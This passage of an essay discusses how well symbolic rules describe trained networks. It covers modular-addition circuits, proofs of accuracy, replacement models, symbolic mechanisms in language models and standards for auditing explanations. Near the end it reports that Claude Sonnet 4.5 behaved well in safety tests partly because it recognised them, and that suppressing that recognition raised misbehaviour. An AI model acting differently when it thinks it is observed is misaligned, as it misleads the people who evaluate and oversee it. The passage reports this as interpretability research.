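This minimal sense of "implementation" is weaker than Smolensky's. He wanted to know whether the symbolic level explains what the network does. In the minimal sense, almost any network implements almost any algorithm that gives the right answers, so the disagreement about whether rules are exact or approximate has to be about a restricted set of maps.

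One example is a causal version of Miller's puzzle. A circuit receives two pairs of inputs and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. One variable records whether the first pair matches, and another records the final answer, which the circuit calculates directly from all four inputs. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but we can define one, because the second pair matches exactly when these two variables agree. The map between the original variables and the set that includes the new one is reversible. Even so, setting the new variable to "match" requires replacing the mechanism that calculates the final answer with one that looks only at the first pair, rather than just changing a value.

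So interventions don't fully solve Miller's problem, because they give us a reason to prefer some variables only if we also say which interventions count as simple or natural. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging this by whether the explanation predicts what the network will do with inputs we haven't tried. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the same method should work with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails with arrows, the explanation covers fewer cases than we thought.

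The same reasoning applies to networks. A new input will fit the proposed algorithm only if the network itself turns that input into the right values of the algorithm's variables. A contrived map gives us no reason to expect this. We can't use the table machine's map to predict what the machine would do with three-digit numbers, because we chose the map's rows one at a time. We should therefore expect failures like that of Sutter and colleagues' maps on new names.

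Geiger and colleagues don't give a general rule for which maps to allow. They think linear maps are a reasonable starting point because later parts of a network can easily read information stored that way. They also expect to need more complex shapes, and cite 2026 work by Karkada and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues on the shapes that models' representations naturally take. The right restriction on maps may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

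Geiger and colleagues also consider whether an approximate explanation can be better than an exact one. If we add an exception to the school rule for the 900 sums that the adding network with weights of 3 gets wrong, the network implements the corrected rule exactly. But under the corrected rule, 0 is the right answer to 995 + 5. We have to compare the network with the school rule to say that it lost a carry, or that c wrongly indicated that there wasn't one. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler rule may also predict new cases better, which is partly true here. For 9,995 + 1,234, the school rule correctly predicts that the network will answer 11,229, whereas the corrected rule covers only numbers up to 999. But for 9,995 + 5, the school rule predicts 10,000 and the network answers 9,000, so we still need the update equation to find out how far to trust the rule.

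## What trained networks show

Nobody chooses a trained network's weights to make it follow a particular rule, so the network must have learned any rule that describes how it works. Researchers have tested for such rules most thoroughly in networks that learned modular addition, in which 10 + 5 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. They have also looked for them in language models.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. It had one attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, and one layer of 512 ordinary units. It learned from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got these right but did badly on the rest, and learned to answer nearly all of them only after about 10,000 passes through the training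 data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then, according to Nanda and colleagues, the network was adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, the method finds 10 + 5 like this:

1. Place each number n on a circle at an angle of 30n degrees. The coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. Combine the coordinates with the identities cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. This gives (0, 1), the point for 3.
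3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(30°(a + b − c)), where a and b are the numbers to add. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9 scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, so a tiny disturbance could change the result. The network therefore used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

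The description fits the network well but not perfectly. The identity for cos(A + B) requires its two products to have equal strength, but on one circle their strengths were 64.6 and 68.5. The five-circle formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 units, a one-circle formula explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activations with the formula's values, accuracy didn't change. The loss, which measures how far the network is from giving the right answers a probability of 1, rose by 3 per cent.

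Replacing the network's final scores with the five-circle formula reduced the loss by about 80 per cent. This is good evidence that the correct answers come from the five circles, but it also shows that the formula does not describe the network exactly, because the formula does the task better. The finite-state machines that researchers extracted from recurrent networks also did better than the networks they came from.

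### The pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two transformers that added modulo 59 with perfect accuracy. One had ordinary attention and added angles, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm. The other had constant attention, so it always gave both numbers the same weight. It had no easy way to multiply coordinates and learned a different algorithm.

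The second network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 and 5 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 225 degrees, halfway between 7 and 8 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies at 45 degrees, on the opposite side of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 90 degrees, the position of 3. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines run down the middle of the slices that give the Pizza algorithm its name.

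The Pizza algorithm's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between consecutive numbers. The Clock algorithm uses only the second factor. The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 1 and 2 but only 0.26 for 10 and 5. For 1 and 7 it is zero, because the numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre itself. The algorithm then can't tell which answer is right. No two numbers are exactly opposite when there are 59 of them, but some pairs come close.

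When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network also made the errors that the Pizza formula predicts. With one circle, it got only 33 per cent of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91 per cent, and with six it got everything right. The extra circles help because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are close on another. The Clock network needed only three circles.

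Both networks give the same answers, so we couldn't have told them apart from their outputs. We also can't assume that a new network uses one of these two methods. Zhong and colleagues trained many more transformers with different widths and strengths of attention. Only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail.

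### How the error depends on width

Neither study explained how a layer of ordinary units doubles an angle. Each of these units is a ReLU, which outputs its total input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

The integral runs from φ = −π to π. The variable s is w(a + b)/2, the angle of the midpoint, and t is wc, the angle of a possible answer. The right-hand side is therefore the Clock score multiplied by two thirds. Each unit has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. This interpretation is based partly on the fact that the angle in a unit's outgoing weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its incoming weights.

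With infinitely many evenly spaced units, the sum would equal the integral. This is an example of Smolensky's limit of many units, and we can calculate how quickly the error shrinks:

| Evenly spaced units for one circle | Largest error, as a share of the right answer's score |
|---|---|
| 8 | 17.8 per cent |
| 16 | 4.0 per cent |
| 32 | 1.0 per cent |

Doubling the number of units divides the error by about four. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, one circle had about 116 units, which would give an error below 0.1 per cent if they were evenly spaced. The measured errors for the network's four circles were between 3 and 5 per cent. The spacing between neighbouring units varied by almost as much as its average, so some parts of the curve had too many rectangles and others too few. Width therefore makes a small error possible, but training doesn't necessarily produce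 one. Yip and colleagues gave all their networks 512 units, so they did not test how the error of trained networks changes with width.

They also trained 150 more networks with different random starting weights. In 100 of the 151 networks, every unit read from and wrote to the same circle, as the description requires. Within those 100, the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the circles.

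A formula can explain 98 per cent of the variance in a network's final scores and still be wrong about its main mechanism. Yip and colleagues also found that, in what was supposed to be a Pizza network, the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of this variance and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input. When they kept only the absolute-value part, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent and the Clock formula 85 per cent. The rest of the scores came mainly from weaker waves that repeat twice as often, which compensate when two numbers are nearly opposite.

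### Looking for one description of both

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes Clock and Pizza networks as versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5.

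Addition modulo 113 doesn't split into smaller remainders like this because 113 is prime, but circles can narrow down the answer in a similar way. In Nanda and colleagues' network, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.9985 on the circle with steps of 14, almost the same as the right answer, but −0.99 on the circle with steps of 35. Combining the circles narrows the several candidates left by each one to a single answer.

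The more general description covers more networks but gives less detail about each. It leaves out, for instance, that a Pizza network will perform poorly on numbers that are nearly opposite each other. Which description is better depends on whether we want to know what these networks have in common or when one of them will fail.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the trigonometric account to a quite different kind of model, a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model was trained on modular addition with images in place of numerals. It also showed grokking and developed periodic features that fit the trigonometric identities. The detailed analysis covers only the simplest version of the task, in which each number always has the same image and the model can produce the answer in one step.

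### Turning an explanation into a proof

Percentages of variance don't measure how badly an explanation could fail on the worst input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to use explanations to prove that networks perform well. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy.

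Their explanation was that the network pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the input 10, 12, 11, 3, the 12 gets about 73 per cent of the attention, and the output is 12. The description fails for very small numbers because the network doesn't reliably copy numbers below about 7, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

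We could prove a minimum accuracy by running a network on all 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs use the explanation to skip most of this work, with worst-case bounds for anything the explanation leaves out.

| Proof | Calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 per cent |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 per cent |
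| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2 per cent |

A cruder way of handling what the explanation leaves out lowered the accuracy that could be proved for the same networks to 0.0003 per cent. A low bound on accuracy can therefore reflect a poor understanding of the network rather than poor performance.

The main obstacle for Gross and colleagues was many small errors with no pattern that they could find. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and the pattern "larger numbers get more attention" is about 620 times as strong in the product as the next strongest pattern. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't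 account for the signs has to allow for 100.

For the integration account of modular addition, Yip and colleagues could also prove only that the errors were below 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the circle, when the actual errors were 3 to 5 per cent. They had a limit on the curve's steepness but no efficient way to calculate how much the errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using this kind of proof to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound with less calculation. Such proofs are also the closest anyone has come to the derivation that Smolensky's principle requires, because the bound follows from the network's weights. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up across layers. If they are right, a description of a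 large network could be very accurate without anyone being able to prove it.

### Simplified networks on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before interpreting it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its activations vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified networks still behave like the originals on unfamiliar inputs.

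Researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences of matched brackets, such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Its first layer seemed to calculate how deeply each bracket was nested, and its second layer used that depth to find the right one.

Friedman and colleagues then reduced the representations that determine attention in the second layer to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made the same predictions as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified network often made different predictions. The simplified network seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions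 that the original needed for new arrangements.

A different simplification led to the opposite error. Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, where the original's accuracy was only about 75 per cent. Someone who relied on the simplified version would have overestimated how well the original network handled deep nesting.

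Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in somewhat larger transformers trained on Java programs to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head (a part of an attention layer) at a time. One head seemed to copy a repeated name by finding where it had appeared before. When this head was simplified, the simplified and original networks agreed on 75 per cent of repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61 per cent in languages the network hadn't seen. The researchers found no clear gap for Java programs with deeper nesting than in training, so new inputs don't always reveal a simplification's flaws.

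Using more varied examples to choose the simplification might help, but some important features cause very little variation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that learned an easy feature and a hard one. When simplified to its two strongest directions, the network identifies the easy feature perfectly but the hard one only at chance. It needs at least four directions to do better. A description that captures most of a network's activity may therefore miss the parts that matter on unfamiliar inputs.

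### How language models add

Arithmetic is only a tiny part of what a language model learns, and researchers have given three accounts of how language models do it.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that each model represents a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For 36 + 59, the positions on the circles are:

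| Circle repeats every | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The line distinguishes 95 from 195. The smaller circles make the answer more reliable because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the circle of ten but only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of a hundred.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with a different first number, then replaced its internal state for that number. Substituting the complete state from the original sum raised the original answer's score by 8.34. A reconstruction from the helix, which needs only nine values, raised it by 7.21, and a standard nine-value summary raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore carries most of the information about the number that the model uses for addition. It did worse than the standard summary at dividing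 by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so it isn't a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then proposed that GPT-J turns the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the answer, as in the Clock algorithm. They fitted formulas for the inputs to 4,587 of the model's units, about 1 per cent of the total. When they held the other units at their average activations, the formulas gave about 75 per cent of the performance obtained with the units' real inputs. But they couldn't isolate the step in which the model applies the trigonometric identities. The helix for the answer also had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

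Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about similar models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models have no single method for arithmetic and rely on a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a unit that responds to a simple pattern in the numbers or the result and raises the scores of answers that fit. For example, the paper classifies one unit as responding to results from 4 to 6 and to the digit pattern 005. The answers whose scores it raises most include "5", "005" and "05", but also "948" and "891", so even this description is only roughly true.

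The two accounts overlap because they can describe the same unit in different terms. Suppose a unit's input depends on the circle of ten and is highest at 5. We can describe the unit as reading part of a helix or as implementing the heuristic "the answer ends in 5". It is still disputed whether these units work together as one algorithm. Without the missing trigonometric step, we know that the model has a helix for the answer, but not that it computes the answer by rotation.

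In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, calculates 36 + 59. They described its processing in terms of features, which are learned combinations of activity that are usually easier to interpret than single units. They found several parallel paths. One determines from the 6 and the 9 that the answer ends in 5. Others use the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate that the answer is about 92. The model then combines these results to get 95.

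This works without a carry. If the answer ends in 5, the candidates are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to 92. As long as the estimate is off by less than 5, combining it with the last digit gives exactly the right answer. The school method therefore describes these steps poorly, but we can explain why it predicts their results correctly, as we could for the network that swapped Jack and Jill.

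Some features work like entries in an addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same number as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a feature that is active for the first two sums must also be active for at least one of the others. No feature can recognise all the sums that equal 5, and only those, in a single step, so the model needs intermediate features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

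Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by suppressing features inside the model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept the same estimate of the sum's size. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The paths do seem to be separate, but the description doesn't predict every result of changing them.

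### What replacement models leave out

Ameisen and colleagues found these features by training a replacement for each of the model's layers of ordinary units. They tested the replacements in a smaller language model with 18 layers. When they used all of the replacements at once, the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) matched the original model's in only 50 per cent of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

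Errors in one layer affect the next, so small errors can cause this. The replacements covered 17 layers. If each layer independently had a 4 per cent chance of spoiling a prediction, about half of the predictions would be spoiled.

For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues get around this by adding back whatever each replacement missed. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model. It reproduces the original model's outputs exactly, but that isn't evidence that the features explain them, because the correction would make any replacement match, however bad. The corrections appear in the resulting diagram as error nodes with nothing leading into them, because the method can't trace where they come from. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them. Researchers then remove the less important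 parts of the diagram to make it readable, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent.

A replacement can also match a model's behaviour without matching the mechanism that produces it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from 2026, takes the type of replacement that Ameisen and colleagues used and tests it on a small logical network whose workings were already known. The network reached its answers through a series of intermediate steps, but the replacement gave the same answers as a sum of one-step shortcuts. The usual training method can encourage this because it rewards explanations with fewer active features. The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, in which two types of replacement sometimes implied very different mechanisms for the same behaviour.

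This makes experiments on the original model especially important. The parallel paths for 36 + 59 are more believable because suppressing features changed the original model's answer, usually as expected from the diagram. From the diagram alone, we couldn't rule out that the real calculation had more steps.

### Symbol-like mechanisms

Language models can also pick up a new rule from a few examples, which is closer than addition is to what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought required symbols. For example, after "cup, tree, cup" and "lamp, fox, lamp", most people would continue "door, sock" with "door". The rule is to repeat the first item, whatever it is.

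Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B, a language model from Meta, works out abstract rules of this general kind. They identified three groups of attention heads that act one after another:

1. Symbol abstraction heads replace each item with a variable that depends on how the items are related. In the example, "door" becomes A and "sock" becomes B.
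2. Symbolic induction heads work with these variables. After the patterns ABA and ABA, they predict that AB will continue with A.
3. Retrieval heads find the item that A stands for, which is "door".

Yang and colleagues argue that these results are a step towards resolving the old dispute, because a network trained on text has developed something like variables. Its mechanism should work for any item that the first heads can label correctly, unlike that of St. John's story network.

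However, a head that mostly tracks an item's role may still carry some information about the item, much as Smolensky's pattern for coffee varied with the container. If the variable A differs slightly between "door" and "cup", and the difference affects the later heads, the three-step rule is only approximately true.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (November 2026) examines when such mechanisms develop in networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw only a few rules and a small vocabulary first solved the task using simple statistics of the sequences. With further training they developed symbolic mechanisms, in a pattern like the grokking of modular addition. Design features that might favour the mechanisms did not affect whether they appeared.

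Training alone produced these mechanisms, which counts against Rosenberg's doubt that a network would come to fit a symbolic description without a designer's help. But the same experiments show that a network can solve a task before the symbolic description applies to it. So even if one of these networks solves the task throughout, a researcher would be right to reject the description early in training and could be right to accept it later.

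## What to require of a high-level explanation of a trained model

Most people who rely on a trained model will never examine its activations. At best, someone will tell them that the model follows rule R. Suppose a shop uses a language model to decide on refunds, and an auditor reports that the model follows this rule: approve requests made within 30 days of purchase and refuse the rest. The auditor tested the rule on 10,000 ordinary requests, and it correctly predicted 9,800 of the model's decisions.

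We need to compare an explanation's accuracy in predicting a model's decisions with a baseline. If the model approves 95 per cent of all requests, someone who guessed "approve" every time would be right 95 per cent of the time.

### What the auditor has to state

Nobody can test the auditor's claim properly until it includes the following details.

| What to state | In the refund example |
|---|---|
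| The variables | The days since purchase, whether there are at most 30 of them, and the decision |
| Whether the claim covers inner steps | Either the model only makes the decisions that the rule predicts, or it also works out whether the purchase is recent and uses the result |
| The map to activations, if the claim covers inner steps | A certain direction in one layer's activations means "recent" above a stated cut-off |
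| The domain of validity | Requests about one item from customers who aren't trying to trick the model, and a list of allowed interventions |
| The tolerated error | Wrong about at most 3 per cent of decisions, or never wrong about a refund above £500 |

The auditor should choose the kind of map before seeing the results, because almost any rule can be made to fit if the maps are unrestricted.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar standard. It treats an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network. Researchers have to say which questions the stand-in should answer and how much each one counts, what form it may take, and how they measure its mistakes. We can then write its average error as

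error = Σ_q μ(q) D(q)

where μ(q) is the weight of question q and D(q) is how wrong the answer to it is. Suppose the refund rule is wrong about 2 per cent of ordinary requests and 90 per cent of requests from people trying to cheat. If cheats send one request in a thousand, the average error is 2.1 per cent. If we give cheats and ordinary customers equal weight, it is 46 per cent, although the rule and the model are the same.

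The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond. The paper describes a similar result for the language model BERT. Even when BERT's weights were random, a simple classifier could use its activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success. As with Kolen's clusters, the auditor should therefore check whether the "recent" variable also appears in a copy of the model with random weights.

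### What 98 per cent accuracy is good for

If the shop receives 50,000 requests a month, the model's decision will differ from the rule's prediction about 1,000 times. So if the rule predicts 47,500 approvals, the true number should be within about 1,000 of that, and probably closer, because unexpected approvals and unexpected refusals partly cancel. This is accurate enough to decide how many people the shop needs to unpack returned goods, if future requests resemble the ones in the test. How the model reaches its decisions doesn't matter for this purpose.

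The same figure is almost useless for ruling out rare harmful behaviour. Suppose the model approves any refund if the message says that head office has already authorised it, and one in 20,000 ordinary requests says this. A sample of 10,000 requests has a 61 per cent chance of containing none like this. If it contains one, the auditor will see one more wrong prediction among about 200.

Even a perfect score would not rule out a lot of harm. If the rule had made no mistakes on the 10,000 requests, the auditor could say with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails on fewer than about one ordinary request in 3,300, which could still mean 15 failures a month. Many more people will also mention head office once they learn that it works.

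To rule the behaviour out, the shop needs a limit on the worst case across a domain that includes dishonest requests. Gross and colleagues proved limits on accuracy for their small networks, but nobody can yet do this for a large language model. The auditor can search for harmful requests instead, but failing to find any doesn't prove there are none.

Editing the model requires different evidence. Suppose the shop wants to shorten the refund period to 14 days. Its website labels every purchase a "recent order" for 30 days, and the model sees both the label and the date. It approves a request if either one shows that the purchase is recent. On ordinary requests the two always agree, so the auditor can't tell from the decisions which one the model uses. Changing one of them at a time doesn't help either:

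| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Bought 20 days ago, with the label | Approve |
| Date changed to 40 days ago, label kept | Approve |
| Date kept, label removed | Approve |
| Date changed and label removed | Refuse |

An engineer might find where the model compares the date with 30 days and change the limit to 14. The model would still approve a request on day 20 because of the label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and argues that it is common in neural networks. When researchers disable one part, other parts often compensate. The paper proposes richer interventions, such as changing the date and the label together.

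The edit could also have side effects. If the model uses the same "recent" variable to decide whether an item is under warranty, changing that variable would alter the answers to warranty questions, which the auditor never tested. Before editing, the engineer needs a claim about the model's inner steps that holds for the activations the edit will produce. Afterwards, someone should test the edited model on its other tasks too.

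### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would find the auditor's rule inadequate for any important decision. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that an explanation of a complicated model "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, we could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and if we don't know when, we can't trust it.

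This is mostly right, with some exceptions. The carry rule is much simpler than the equations of the adding network with weights of 12, but it is exactly right about the network's answers and about when the network carries. Rudin could reply that we should then use the rule instead of the network. An explanation such as "the model approves every honest request made within a week" can also be correct but incomplete. A 10 per cent error is much less worrying if we know where it occurs, as we do for the 900 sums that the network with weights of 3 gets wrong. The refund auditor doesn't know where the errors occur.

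Rudin's other, stronger argument is that an explanation can make almost the same predictions as a model while using completely different information. American courts use a proprietary program called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race directly. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name also fits the refund rule until someone tests the model's inner steps.

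This part of the argument needs a strict view of approximate truth, close to Antony and Levine's, on which matching outputs is not enough.

Rudin proposes using models that people can understand from the start. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS. The refund shop should probably do the same and check the date with a line of code instead of its language model. But nobody knows how to write a short replacement for everything else a language model does, so we still need to explain the models we can't replace.

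### False descriptions that help

The philosopher Will Fleisher thinks critics such as Rudin ask for too much. His *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) defends LIME, a common way of explaining single decisions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's decision on each, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts those decisions. The sum can reveal which features matter even though the model doesn't calculate it. In one case, LIME showed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was relying on the snow in the background.

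Fleisher compares LIME to the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they didn't interact. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27°C in 25 litres, the law gives a pressure about 0.4 per cent higher than the van der Waals equation, which allows for the interactions. In half a litre, the difference is about 25 per cent. Physicists use the law anyway because it is simple and they know when it works.

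Some idealizations leave out things that make almost no difference, as the ideal gas law does at low pressure. Others leave out things that do matter, to make one pattern easier to see. Fleisher's example is a model of why vampire bats share food, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both kinds can help us understand, but the second is dangerous if we want to rule out rare harm. For example, leaving out the effect of mentioning head office makes the refund rule easier to understand, but hides the behaviour the shop most needs to know about.

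Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks how to distinguish a useful idealization from a deceptive one. In 2021 a Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution from roads as spreading only five kilometres, but pollution from farms as spreading much further. This made the calculation easier, but it put too much of the blame on farmers. Sullivan would therefore first ask what an explanation is for, then choose a test that suits that purpose.

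One possible test is whether the explanation correctly predicts the model's output for every input. Another is whether the model's decision stays the same when we remove the features that are irrelevant according to the explanation. The second test is better at showing which features matter, but it isn't enough in the refund case. The model still approves the request from day 20 if we remove only the label or only the date. So the explanation that only the date matters passes for this request, and so does the explanation that only the label matters. An engineer who relied on either one would edit the model incorrectly.

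Sullivan concludes that LIME and a similar method, SHAP, often fail as idealizations. In one comparison of explanation methods, even the best agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time. Sullivan also points out that physicists know where the gas law stops working, but a customer who gets an explanation from a shop may not know that it is simplified.

Fleisher accepts that current methods often give conflicting results and defends only the principle that a false model can provide understanding. That principle fits Smolensky's view well when someone can derive the idealization's limits from the underlying system, as physicists can for a gas.

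### Whether there is a short rule to find

A more basic worry is that large models may have no compact mechanisms to describe. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can follow perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, we could probably have built a much smaller model.

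This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a weaker one against a short explanation of one behaviour, since much of a language model's size is presumably used for other behaviours. Five circles explain most of what Nanda and colleagues' network does when it adds modulo 113. But that network did only one task, which people could already describe in a line of mathematics. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago. For tasks like that, their doubt is close to Smolensky's Hypothesis 8c, that complete and precise descriptions in terms of concepts are generally intractable.

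They also argue that compression loses the edge cases, which are often where the risks are. The refund model's response to "head office" is one example. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, as evidence that explanations tend to cover too little. Researchers spent months finding a group of units involved in one task, and those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

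Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend describing models at a high level by studying patterns across many units directly, as meteorologists study storms without tracking molecules. They report using such patterns to make models more honest. This approach assumes only Van Gulick's view that a good generalisation is worth having at whatever level we find it. But their point about edge cases applies here too, because a change that makes a model more honest on average may fail in the rare situations that matter most.

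Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the charge that research on mechanisms is reductionist. Biologists find mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. So a mechanism can be high-level, but this doesn't answer the argument about size. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to a different complaint, that the research has produced few important innovations. It cites the discovery of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next last time, and credits that discovery with leading to better designs for another type of model. Partial explanations can therefore be useful even if complete ones are out of reach.

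### Judging explanations by their uses

Some researchers now want to judge explanations mainly by what people can do with them. Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular addition study, and others on his team at Google DeepMind argue for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. They could reduce the error of these descriptions, but they couldn't say what a smaller, nonzero error meant. They learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. For instance, they had expected classifiers built from the features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly didn't.

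Their main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about what the model was doing.

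So a very incomplete description was enough to show that the tests were misleading, but not how often the model would misbehave in real use. The intervention only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have recognised some tests. Nanda's team also warns that such interventions can have side effects.

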